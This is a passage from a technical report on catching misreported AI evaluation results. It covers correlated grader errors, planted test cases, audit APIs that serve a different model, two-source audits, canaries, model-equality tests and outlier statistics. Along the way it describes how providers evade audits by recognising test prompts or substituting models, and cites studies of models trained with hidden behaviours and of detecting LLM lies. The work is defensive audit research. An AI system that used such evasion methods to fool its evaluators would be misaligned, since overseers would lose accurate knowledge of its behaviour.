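If nρ is 1 or more, no number of evaluations is enough.

| Correlation (ρ) | Highest effective number | Evaluations for a 5-point misreport | Evaluations for a 3-point misreport | Smallest misreport that unlimited evaluations detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 20 | 2.5 points |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4 | No number | 3.5 points |
| 0.391 | 2.6 | 40 | No number | 4.9 points |

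These correlations are illustrative. A correlation of 0.1 barely changes the number of evaluations needed to detect the larger misreport, but nearly triples it for the smaller, 3-point one. Above about 0.15, no number of evaluations can detect the 3-point misreport at this power, because the shared error alone is too large.

The count of 40 is very sensitive to ρ, the correlation between evaluators. It would be 24 if ρ were 0.38 and nearly 100 if ρ were 0.40. Nobody could estimate ρ precisely enough to choose between these numbers, so in practice a count of 40 means that recruiting more evaluators of the same kind is a poor plan. Reducing ρ from 0.391 to 0.2 would lower the count to four.

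The table also assumes that the outside evaluators share errors with each other but not with the developer. If they use the developer's harness and the harness inflates scores, their results will be inflated by the same amount and there will be no gap to detect.

### Whether different AI graders help

Using graders from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, graders from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for graders from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined graders from different families.

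In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in a much larger set of 71 models, using their answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had built them. When a model from Google and one from a company called Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Using those two models as separate graders would in effect provide only one independent evaluation.

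Faulty answer keys may explain part of this agreement. If the key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer will appear to share an error, and this will happen more often with accurate models.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. If outside evaluators used such judges, their scores could appear to confirm a developer's inflated claim.

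The size of the correlation depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. At that level, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, since an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated Kohli's measurement with 32 judges. The larger panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes on the three datasets, in each case less than Kohli's panel of nine was worth. The formula implies an average correlation of between 0.43 and 0.49 in the larger panel. The effective number also depends on the judges' purpose. When the aim was to reproduce the whole range of human answers instead of the most common one, the 32 judges were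 worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people.

Choosing judges whose errors differ works better than adding more judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with judges whose errors were less similar. This raised one measure of the panel's effective size by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the replacements ranked only between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. A competent evaluator with unusual methods may therefore add more to a group than another excellent one with the usual methods.

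AI grading can also make different tests look alike. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and looked at which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they compared two possible reasons for similar rankings, a shared concept and a shared type of scoring. When they separated AI-graded tests from all others, a shared type of scoring strongly predicted similar rankings (coefficient 0.526), but a shared concept didn't help predict them (−0.058). When they divided the tests into three formats instead of two, a shared concept did help, but only half as much as a shared format.

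AI-graded tests also ask for written answers, so the answer format might be the cause. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because written tests with mechanical scoring did not separate clearly from multiple-choice ones. Two AI-graded refusal tests may therefore rank models in the same order because of the kinds of answers AI graders score highly, rather than because of which models refuse harmful requests.

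### Why agreement cannot show independence

Evaluators who all agree may all be wrong for the same reason. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier programming experiments treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, so the experiments could not have found an error that both versions shared.

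Shared errors also make results look more precise than they are. They move all the results together, so the scatter among evaluators reflects only the errors they don't share. If ten evaluations each have a standard error of 2.8 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.391, the results will typically scatter by only about 2.2 points. A reader who assumed independence would then calculate a standard error of 0.7 for their average, when the true figure is 1.9. With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, that reader would accuse almost half the developers whose claims were true of misreporting.

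Evaluators whose errors are more correlated agree more closely, so readers can't use close agreement as evidence of low correlation. To measure the correlation, they need some cases in which they know the right answer without asking the evaluators.

### Estimating the correlation from known answers

To estimate ρ for a group of evaluators, give all of them the same items with answers that are already certain. For AI graders, these could be responses that several experts have checked by hand. Record which items each grader gets wrong, calculate the correlation for every pair, and average the results. For right-or-wrong grading, the correlation between graders 1 and 2 is

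φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of items that each grader gets wrong, and p₁₂ is the share that both get wrong. Suppose two graders each get 60 of 300 items wrong, or 20%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 12 items, or 4%. If they are both wrong on 30, or 10%, the correlation is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.375. If every pair in a group of five has this correlation, the five graders provide as much information as two independent graders.

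Kohli's estimates became stable with about 200 to 300 items, which most evaluators could manage. The items should resemble the real work, because the correlation between errors varies by task.

The correlation does not capture an error that is the same on every item or every model. If all evaluators measure refusal rates exactly 5 points too high, their errors never vary, so the correlation misses them. Calculating the average error against the known answers does reveal it. In the panel of Li and colleagues, this constant error made up 11% of the total error on MNLI, 5% on SNLI and almost none on AlphaNLI. It could easily be larger for evaluators who all use the same harness.

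### Planting known cases

Items with known answers can test a grader, but testing an entire evaluation requires planting a model or result with a known property and checking whether the evaluators find it. If two evaluators each miss 20% of planted misreports and their errors are independent, they should both miss the same 4%. If they both miss the same 12%, adding the second evaluator reduces missed misreports by 40% rather than 80%. Measuring this overlap requires no assumption about ρ.

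Planted cases can also expose a blind spot that comparing graders with each other would not. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule, in correct engineering solutions without changing the numbers. Each of four AI judges recognised at most about a third of the errors. Any two judges must therefore have missed at least about a third of them in common.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator examine each model 16 times. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with basic tools and 58.0% with the best tool. Success varied widely by behaviour. With basic tools, the investigator found an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Repeating the same investigation helps little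 when the method rarely finds the behaviour.

Using a different method for the second attempt helps more. When the investigator could also read the results of an automated set of test conversations, it did slightly worse overall but found the deference in 41 of 64 attempts. If attempts on the same behaviour succeed independently, at least one of two basic investigations would find it 46% of the time. Replacing one of them with an investigation that includes the test results would raise that to 74%.

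Evaluators should not know which cases are planted. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that forensic analysts may behave differently when they know they are taking a test, which can inflate their measured accuracy. The Houston Forensic Science Center avoids this by slipping mock cases into its laboratories' routine work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a separate quality division prepares the samples and knows the expected answers. Between 2015 and 2018, the laboratories completed 901 of these cases, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests. A public body could similarly mix altered models or altered score reports into the work it sends to AI evaluators.

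Even secret planted cases can overstate how well an evaluator detects errors, because real errors may be harder to find. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that turns questions into database queries and withholds answers that its checks flag as doubtful. Checks with fixed rules withheld every planted error of the kind they were built for, and those using an AI judge withheld 70% to 90%. The same system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced on its own. The share of planted misreports an evaluator catches is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the share of real ones it would catch.

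Detection rates estimated from a small number of planted cases are also very uncertain. An evaluator that catches 16 out of 20 has an apparent detection rate of 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%.

### Varying the test, harness and grader

Once someone has estimated how much evaluators share, the most direct way to reduce it is to assign them different tests, harnesses and graders. Leaving the choice to each evaluator may not work, because all of them may pick the most popular option. Four evaluators can cover two of each like this:

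| Evaluator | Test | Harness | Grader | Measured refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | E | 88% |
| 2 | A | D | F | 80% |
| 3 | B | C | F | 80% |
| 4 | B | D | E | 88% |

Any two of these evaluators share exactly one of the test, the harness and the grader. Suppose each of those three causes 20% of the squared error and the remaining 40% is independent across evaluators. If all four evaluators used the same test, harness and grader, their errors would have a correlation of 0.6, and together they would be equivalent to 1.4 independent evaluations. With the arrangement in the table, the correlation is 0.2 and they are equivalent to 2.5. Getting four independent evaluations would take four tests, four harnesses and four graders.

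The arrangement also helps locate a common cause. In this example, the average is 84% for both tests and both harnesses, but 88% with grader E and 80% with grader F. The graders are therefore the likely source of the disagreement, and testing them on responses with known answers can show which is wrong. If all four evaluators had used grader E, they would have agreed on 88%, and their results would have given no sign of a problem with the graders.

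An odd interaction between tests and harnesses is another possible explanation for the four numbers, because grader E is used only when test A is paired with harness C or test B with harness D. Running all eight combinations of test, harness and grader would distinguish the two explanations. Psychologists use a similar design, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959, to separate what a questionnaire measures from the effect of how its questions are asked. Desai and colleagues adapted it for AI benchmarks, though existing benchmarks don't vary systematically enough to fill in every combination.

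All eight combinations can share an error if nobody varied its source. If the model recognises both tests as tests, or the developer gives everyone the same altered model, all eight results will contain the error and may agree perfectly.

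## When the developer controls what evaluators can see

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests, but the version its customers use refuses 80%. Ten evaluators ask to check the claim. The developer gives them all the same API, which lets software send prompts to a model and receive answers, but connects it to a more cautious model that does refuse 95%. The evaluators may have different funding, harnesses and graders, but they will all report about 95%, and so will any additional evaluator given the same API.

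Companies that resell access to models have produced a similar pattern. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several developers' official APIs with three unofficial resellers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through each reseller, with the resellers' scores within a point of each other. Three evaluators who each used a different reseller would have outvoted a fourth who used Google's API, and the majority would have been wrong by about 47 points.

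### Why one interface is not enough

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) proves that an auditor with only one interface can't detect this kind of deception. The paper considers a platform whose algorithm accepts or rejects applicants. The law requires the platform to accept women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. A regulator checks this by sending test applications to an audit API. The platform can see the applications and knows what the regulator will calculate.

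The proof has two cases. If some set of answers to the test applications would pass, a platform that discriminates can return those answers, and the regulator sees exactly what a fair platform might have sent. If no set of answers would pass, every platform fails the test, including the fair ones. The test doesn't separate honest platforms from dishonest ones in either case, no matter how many applications the regulator sends.

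The proof assumes that the platform can produce whatever answers it needs. Producing them is easy for a developer that wants a low score on a dangerous ability, because it can have the model refuse or answer badly. Inflating a capability score through the audit API is harder. To get a high score on hard mathematics, for example, the developer needs something that can solve the problems, such as a stronger unreleased model or more computing time per answer.

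### Checking the interface against a second source

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' Two-Source Audit Model adds a source of answers that the platform doesn't control. The auditor collects some answers from this trusted source, works out what the audit API should have returned in each case, and counts the mismatches.

One mismatch proves manipulation if the two sources correspond perfectly, but they usually don't. For example, the audit API might require an applicant's gender while the public website only collects a name. The auditor has to guess gender from first names, and wrong guesses produce mismatches even when the platform is honest. The auditor therefore needs to know how many mismatches to expect by chance.

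Let q be the accuracy of this mapping between the sources, v the number of cross-checks, and γ (gamma) the share of answers that the platform alters. An honest platform produces a mismatch with probability 1 − q. With manipulation, the probability is

γq + (1 − γ)(1 − q)

The first term covers altered answers that the mapping correctly exposes, and the second covers unaltered answers that the mapping gets wrong. The number of mismatches in v checks follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in v tosses of a biased coin.

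Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use a mapping with 94.2% accuracy and 127 cross-checks. An honest platform then produces about 7.4 mismatches on average. The threshold is the smallest number that an honest platform stays at or below at least 95% of the time, which is 12. An auditor who flags 13 or more mismatches will wrongly accuse 3.3% of honest platforms. (Flagging 12 as well would raise this to 6.6%.)

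If the platform alters 6% of its answers, the chance of a mismatch in each cross-check rises from 5.8% to 11.1%, and the average number of mismatches rises to about 14. The auditor will see 13 or more, and so catch the platform, 66% of the time. With 200 cross-checks instead of 127, the auditor will catch it 86% of the time.

A better mapping helps even more. The next table keeps 127 cross-checks and 6% of answers altered.

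| Accuracy of the mapping | Mismatches needed to flag the platform | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 34 | 23% |
| 94.2% | 13 | 66% |
| 99% | 4 | 98% |
| 100% | 1 | Over 99.9% |

In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' simulation, a classifier predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, and gives women a favourable answer at only 24% of the rate for men. To appear fair, the platform has to change 32% of the women's unfavourable answers. The audit caught this 70% of the time, using 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks. If the platform had altered 32% of all answers, the formula would predict about 43 mismatches and almost certain detection. The detection rate was probably lower because the 32% applies only to women with unfavourable answers, who are a fraction of the people checked.

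Detection also depends on which answers the platform changes. When it changed answers only for the women who had come closest to a favourable one, the chance of catching the platform fell to 37%. A real platform could find these cases easily, as a simulated one can, so 70% is an optimistic estimate of the chance of catching a platform that wants to avoid detection.

The auditor must measure the mapping's accuracy without the platform's help. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the platform supplies the accuracy figure, it can always choose one that hides the manipulation. In the example, a platform that alters 6% of its answers could declare that the mapping is only 88.9% accurate. The auditor would then expect about 14 mismatches from an honest platform and raise the threshold from 12 to 20. The chance of catching the platform would fall from 66% to 4%, and more cross-checks would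 not raise it.

### Trusted sources for a language model

For a language model, the easiest second source to access is the product the public uses. An evaluator can open ordinary accounts, send the same prompts to the product and the audit API, and compare the answers. The comparison works only if the developer can't recognise the evaluator's accounts, so Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest changing network addresses and imitating normal users.

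The product and the API can also differ for innocent reasons. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, notes that a chat product may add moderation filters and hidden instructions, and that developers often update models without announcing it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by sending identical prompts to each chat product and the closest matching API within seconds of each other. Across nine benchmarks, the APIs scored 3.4 points higher on average.

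Some gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API than in the product on a test of whether a model flatters users by taking their side. Adding publicly circulated copies of the products' hidden instructions to the API requests only reduced the average gap, ignoring direction, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that the product and the API ran exactly the same model, so some of the gap may come from a difference in models.

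Wang and colleagues also put the same question to the same product twice, and both answers were right or both were wrong 94.8% of the time. An auditor would therefore see mismatches on about 5% of questions even if the developer were honest, close to the 5.8% in the worked example. The true mismatch rate between an API and a product is probably higher. Since the auditor can't ask the developer for that rate, the best option may be to compare the two through ordinary customer accounts before announcing an audit, when the developer has less reason to serve anything unusual.

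Downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are a much better source because anyone can run them and the developer can't change a copy that someone else has saved. This let outsiders test the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, a US government institute, downloaded the Chinese company's model and ran it on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's API. It chose a compressed version because that seemed to be what Z.ai served to users, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up.

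In the same report, CAISI tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through APIs because their weights aren't public. For its capability tests, it used versions of three of these models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. This is a sensible way to find out the most a model can do, but it means the evaluator has to trust someone else about which model answered.

A developer could also give an evaluator a private copy of a closed model. The developer then couldn't change answers during the test, but the evaluator would still have to establish that customers receive the same model. Conversations that users saved before the audit can help, because the developer can't rewrite them. However, users tend to save unusual conversations, and an old answer may come from a version the developer has since replaced.

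Under the earlier counting rule, one trusted result is enough to identify the false ones for a single property. But a source counts as trusted only if it measures the property the developer made a claim about. If the claim concerns the API, an honest score from the chat product could differ from the API's true score by several points.

### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

An evaluator may want to check whether two interfaces serve the same model before comparing their scores. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this that needs only the text of the answers.

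1. Take 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of a Wikipedia article.
2. Collect about ten continuations of each prompt from each source, up to 50 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. Measure how similar two continuations are by counting the positions where they have the same token.
4. Add the average similarity within the first source to the average within the second, and subtract twice the average similarity between them.

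If both sources serve the same model, the result should be close to zero, because answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same one. To see how large the result could be by chance, the evaluator can pool the answers and repeat the calculation on many random splits of them into two groups. The test flags the pair if the original result is larger than 95% of those from the random splits.

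Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had compressed or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical pattern). Its median power was 77.4%. When one model was completely replaced with another, the test detected the change almost every time, except between close relatives in the Llama family, where power was about 75%. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each service cost less than a dollar to test. Eleven served something measurably different from the weights Meta had released.

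Copies of the same model can differ measurably without anyone being dishonest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large differences even at a reputable host, because companies run models on different software. It also found that the test's power to detect compression of a smaller model was usually close to 5%, about the rate at which the test flags identical models.

A provider can make detection harder by substituting another model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case for models with public weights. The evaluator runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest choices, such as a different temperature, tend to make the whole batch more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still extremely surprising.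 The threshold is high enough to allow for any of 16 to 19 set-ups that an honest provider might use.

With 200 requests, the method's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 services that appeared honest. The next table shows how often the method caught services that claimed to offer Qwen3.8-27B but answered some ordinary user requests with another model.

| Model secretly used | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
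|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper relative | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows concern the same substitute, so the host's settings alone can determine whether anyone notices it. The developer's own version of its previous release was practically undetectable, and an older release is probably the easiest substitute for a developer to use. Under the same allowance for honest set-ups, Gao and colleagues' test had no power against 10% substitution in the experiments that included it.

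Any of these tests can fail if the provider recognises the test prompts and sends them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that resemble ordinary use.

Zhang and colleagues ran Gao and colleagues' test and a second test, LLMmap, on 24 model services from their three resellers. LLMmap compares a service's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models and picks the most similar model. It matched 11 of the 24 services to the wrong model. To check the tests, Zhang and colleagues built six services of their own, three honest and three with substitutes. LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions and had a false alarm rate of 3%, while Gao and colleagues' test missed 19% and had a false alarm rate of 5%.

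But LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, even though its medical score had fallen by more than half. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why the score fell, but the resellers may have been serving the right model with settings that damaged its answers. An evaluator checking a score should therefore compare scores as well as identities.

These tests also need samples from a genuine copy of the model. For a closed model, only the developer has one, so outsiders can catch a dishonest reseller more easily than a dishonest developer. Outsiders can still compare the developer's audit API with its public API, which should serve the same model with the same settings.

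### Audits that hide which answers count

A company can sometimes mislead an auditor without a substitute model if it can see what the auditor is looking for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements, which Japanese regulators searched for scams using particular keywords and celebrity names. Meta tracked those searches, ran them itself and deleted the scam advertisements they returned, which made its platform appear to have fewer scams than it did.

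One defence is to include test items for which the auditor already knows the model's real answer, perhaps from the public product. Godinot and colleagues call them canaries. If the developer alters a share γ of its answers without knowing which items are canaries, the chance that it alters at least one of h canaries is

1 − (1 − γ)^h

In the refusal example, the developer has to turn 15% of the answers into refusals to raise the refusal rate from 80% to 95%. Ten canaries give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the change. For the same chance, the auditor needs 32 canaries if the developer alters only 5% of answers, and 161 if it alters 1%. These numbers assume the model always gives the same answer to the same request. If it doesn't, the auditor has to count mismatches against a threshold, as in the two-source audit.

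Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 people, half from each of two groups, a developer who changes only two answers can hide a one-percentage-point difference in how often the groups receive a favourable decision. Their protocol is designed to force the developer to change more answers by hiding which ones the auditor will use.

The auditor and developer agree on a large set of candidate questions. The developer answers all of them and records the answers in a table, with a cryptographic commitment that would reveal any later change. The auditor then picks a random subset and retrieves only those answers through private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request, which the developer's computer combines with the whole table, so the developer can't tell which entry the auditor wanted. Only the auditor can decrypt the reply. Each lookup took 28 milliseconds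 for a 128-megabyte table, so computing time is not a serious obstacle.

Godinot and colleagues simulated a developer that wanted to hide half of a model's unfairness. In one experiment, the model predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and its rate of positive predictions differed by 16.4 percentage points between racial groups. The developer had to change 39 answers in an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, but 156 when the audited cases were hidden among 2,778 candidates. The chance that 50 canaries would catch the developer rose from 68% to 90%, assuming the developer failed to recognise 80% of them.

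This probably overstates the benefit. The chance of hitting a canary depends on the share of answers altered, and doubling the number of candidates doesn't by itself change that share, because it also doubles the number of changes needed. The share rises only because the developer can't predict the random subset and has to leave a safety margin. The simulated developer wants an 80% chance of passing, but the cautious bound that Godinot and colleagues use to set the margin would make it larger than the permitted gap. They therefore count the 156 changes that would remove the gap completely. A calculation based on ordinary sampling error gives about 94 changes for an 80% chance of passing, and the canaries would then catch the developer about 75% of the time.

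The protocol helped least on a dataset of social media posts, where one of the two groups made up only 8% of the cases and the developer had little unfairness to hide. With fifty canaries, an ordinary audit caught the developer 1.5% of the time, and an audit with the hidden subset did so 2.8% of the time.

Hiding the subset also doesn't help if the developer uses a substitute model to answer every candidate question, since any subset will then give the same false picture. Only the canaries can expose the substitution, and only if the auditor got the canaries' answers from a source the developer didn't control.

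### What a cryptographic certificate proves

Cryptography can address model substitution more directly. A developer can publish a commitment to its model, a short code that hides the weights but can't later be matched to different ones. It can then show that the committed model achieved a certain score by using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Customers can demand a similar proof that each answer they receive came from the same model. If the developer provides all of these, it can't pass the audit with one model and serve another.

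The certified score can still be misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) points out that many certification schemes let the developer see the test data before it commits to a model. The developer can then construct training data that makes the model do well on the test and badly elsewhere. In one of the paper's attacks, every step of the proof was valid and the model passed the audit with over 99% accuracy, but it got less than 30% of new examples from the same source right.

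Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some of the papers don't specify how the auditor chooses the test data, and Luck and colleagues count their schemes as vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, as several of the papers suggest.

Their remedy is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test data that is independent of the model and its training data. If the developer learns much of the data during the audit, the auditor can't safely reuse it for the next model. A public benchmark fails this requirement from the start, so a certificate for a score on one proves only the score. To support a claim about general ability, the auditor needs a continuing supply of new questions, which is expensive when experts have to write them.

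### Trading access for queries and computing power

Developers often resist giving outsiders access to a model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report that the three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems could not even query the main model involved. The paper's experiments examine whether an auditor can compensate for limited access with more queries or more computing power.

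For each of three tasks, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as the auditor. They varied how many queries the auditor had, how large its network was, and how much of the audited model it could access. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the model's final answer. The next level added the numerical score behind the answer, and further levels added the activity of the model's hidden layers (the intermediate steps of its calculation), starting with the layer nearest the output.

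In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives one input but returns the model's response to another. The model gives the opposite answer to that other input with similar confidence, so the response looks plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured the auditor's success by the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They used the same measure for detecting lies by language models, and average error for estimating unfairness.

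| Task | More queries | More computing power | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating unfairness | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detecting manipulation | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, if the auditor sees more than answers | Rarely helps | Success rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Detecting lies | Success rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Success rises by at most 0.035 with the most data | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further one at most 0.01 |

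An auditor that saw only final answers could not detect manipulation, even with 1,400 queries per model. This agrees with the proof that one interface isn't enough. Seeing the numerical score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it plausibly retains information about which input the model really received.

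Queries could partly replace access in the lie detection task. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the auditor's success averaged 0.90, compared with 0.92 for 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A developer and an auditor could reasonably negotiate over a difference that small. But the lie detectors transferred poorly. With full access and all the data, success fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds, and more data sometimes made this worse.

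The manipulation result comes from 1,500 small classifiers, each with five numeric inputs and three hidden layers. Nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for a language model with billions of weights. The lie detection experiments did use language models with up to 72 billion weights, but they tested whether a model was lying, not whether a developer had tampered with its answers. The auditors also learned from labelled examples of manipulation, which a real auditor may not have.

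The simulated developer was also fairly careless, since it passed on hidden activity from the wrong input. If a developer runs a complete substitute model, the hidden activity and the answers will be consistent because both come from the substitute. An auditor with full access to that model would find nothing wrong, and would need a second source to learn which model customers are using.

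## Finding the inconsistent result among evaluations of one property

Evaluators may get conflicting results even when they all test the model that customers use, and readers then have to work out which result is false. Measurement laboratories have faced this problem for decades, and their statistical tests also work on published AI scores. If evaluators share their answers to individual items as well as their totals, other methods can estimate each evaluator's accuracy without an answer key.

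Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 90% of harmful requests, when the true rate is 80%. Six outside evaluators also measure the refusal rate. The developer and evaluators each report a result for 400 requests of their own, sent in four batches of 100.

| Evaluator | Refusal rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the developer) | 90% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 77% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 79% | 2.0 |
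| 4 | 80% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 80% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 83% | 2.0 |

The standard errors are rounded to the nearest half-point. The developer's is smaller because percentages near 100 vary less by chance.

### Do the results agree overall?

A chi-squared test checks whether the results differ by more than their standard errors allow. First take an average that gives more weight to precise results, by weighting each one by 1 divided by its squared standard error. Then divide each result's distance from this average by its standard error, square it and add up the squares:

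χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / sᵢ²

Here xᵢ is a result, sᵢ its standard error and x̄ the weighted average, which is 82.3% in the example. If all the results are honestly reported, χ² averages N − 1, or 6, and exceeds 12.6 only 5% of the time. The seven results give 39.3, so they are clearly inconsistent. The six outside results alone give 5.0, the average for six honestly reported results.

The international committee for chemical measurement (CCQM) treats the test as a guide to judgement. Its *Estimation of a consensus KCRV and associated Degrees of Equivalence* (2013) says there is no reason for suspicion if the test statistic is below N − 1, and that inconsistency seems clear if it is above the 5% threshold. For values in between, it advises laboratories to consider other information, such as how well the participants agreed in earlier comparisons.

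The chi-squared test can miss a moderate misreport. If the developer had claimed 85%, χ² would have been 11.5, below the threshold. Yet 85% is significantly higher than the average of the six outside results, by 2.5 standard errors. The chi-squared test is weaker here because it allows for chance errors in all seven results, while comparing the developer's result directly with that average tests only the developer's claim. But the direct comparison is fair only if the reader decided to check the developer before seeing the scores, since picking out the highest of seven results amounts to checking all seven.

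*A Bayesian approach to the linking of key comparisons* (2015) describes a similar failure among national measurement laboratories, whose data passed the usual chi-squared test at the 5% level but failed a more rigorous one. Raising one laboratory's stated uncertainty from 4.0 to 11.2 nanometres noticeably changed the reference value for its group.

The result also depends heavily on whether the standard errors are realistic. Those in the example cover only chance variation across 400 requests. If variation between evaluators adds 3 points to each, χ² falls from 39.3 to 9.0 and even the 10-point inflation passes the χ² test, although the direct comparison still detects it at 2.7 standard errors. CCQM warns that laboratories can rarely rule out undetected differences of this kind, and AI evaluators probably can't either.

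### Looking for an outlier

Grubbs' test checks whether one result is unusually far from the rest. According to NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, it divides the furthest result's distance from the plain average by the standard deviation of all the results. The seven results have an average of 81.4% and a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so the developer's figure gives 8.6/4.2, or 2.04. LibreTexts' *Critical Values for Grubb's Test* lists the threshold for seven results as 2.02 at the 5% level and 2.14 at the 1% level. The developer's figure is therefore an outlier at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. CCQM recommends rejecting results automatically only at the 1% level or a stricter one.

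The test gives surprisingly weak evidence against a figure 10 points too high because the false result pulls the average towards itself and doubles the standard deviation, which would be only 2.0 points without it. A version of the test described in NIST's *Grubbs Test* avoids the inflated standard deviation by using a value known from elsewhere. If that value is 2 points, the statistic is 4.3, which is above the 5% threshold of about 2.3 for a suspiciously high result.

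The ordinary test also ignores how precise each result is. *An outlier-resistant indicator of anomalies among inter-laboratory comparison data with associated uncertainty* (Ellison, 2018) gives an example in which thirteen laboratories measured electrical conductivity. The highest and lowest results looked like outliers, but both laboratories had stated uncertainties large enough to cover the gap. The results that did conflict were less extreme and had small stated uncertainties. AI evaluations could easily produce the same pattern if one evaluator runs 50 questions and another runs 5,000.

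### Two false results that hide each other

Suppose evaluator 7 also reports 90%, perhaps because it borrowed the developer's scoring software. The standard deviation rises to 5.3 points, and Grubbs' statistic falls from 2.04 to 1.42. The second false result makes the first look normal, an effect statisticians call masking. With five honest results and two matching false ones, the statistic for the false pair cannot exceed 1.46, however high the false results are.

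Removing outliers one at a time doesn't help, because the test detects none at the first step. NIST suggests the generalized extreme studentized deviate test, which requires only an upper limit on the number of outliers. That limit plays the same role as f.

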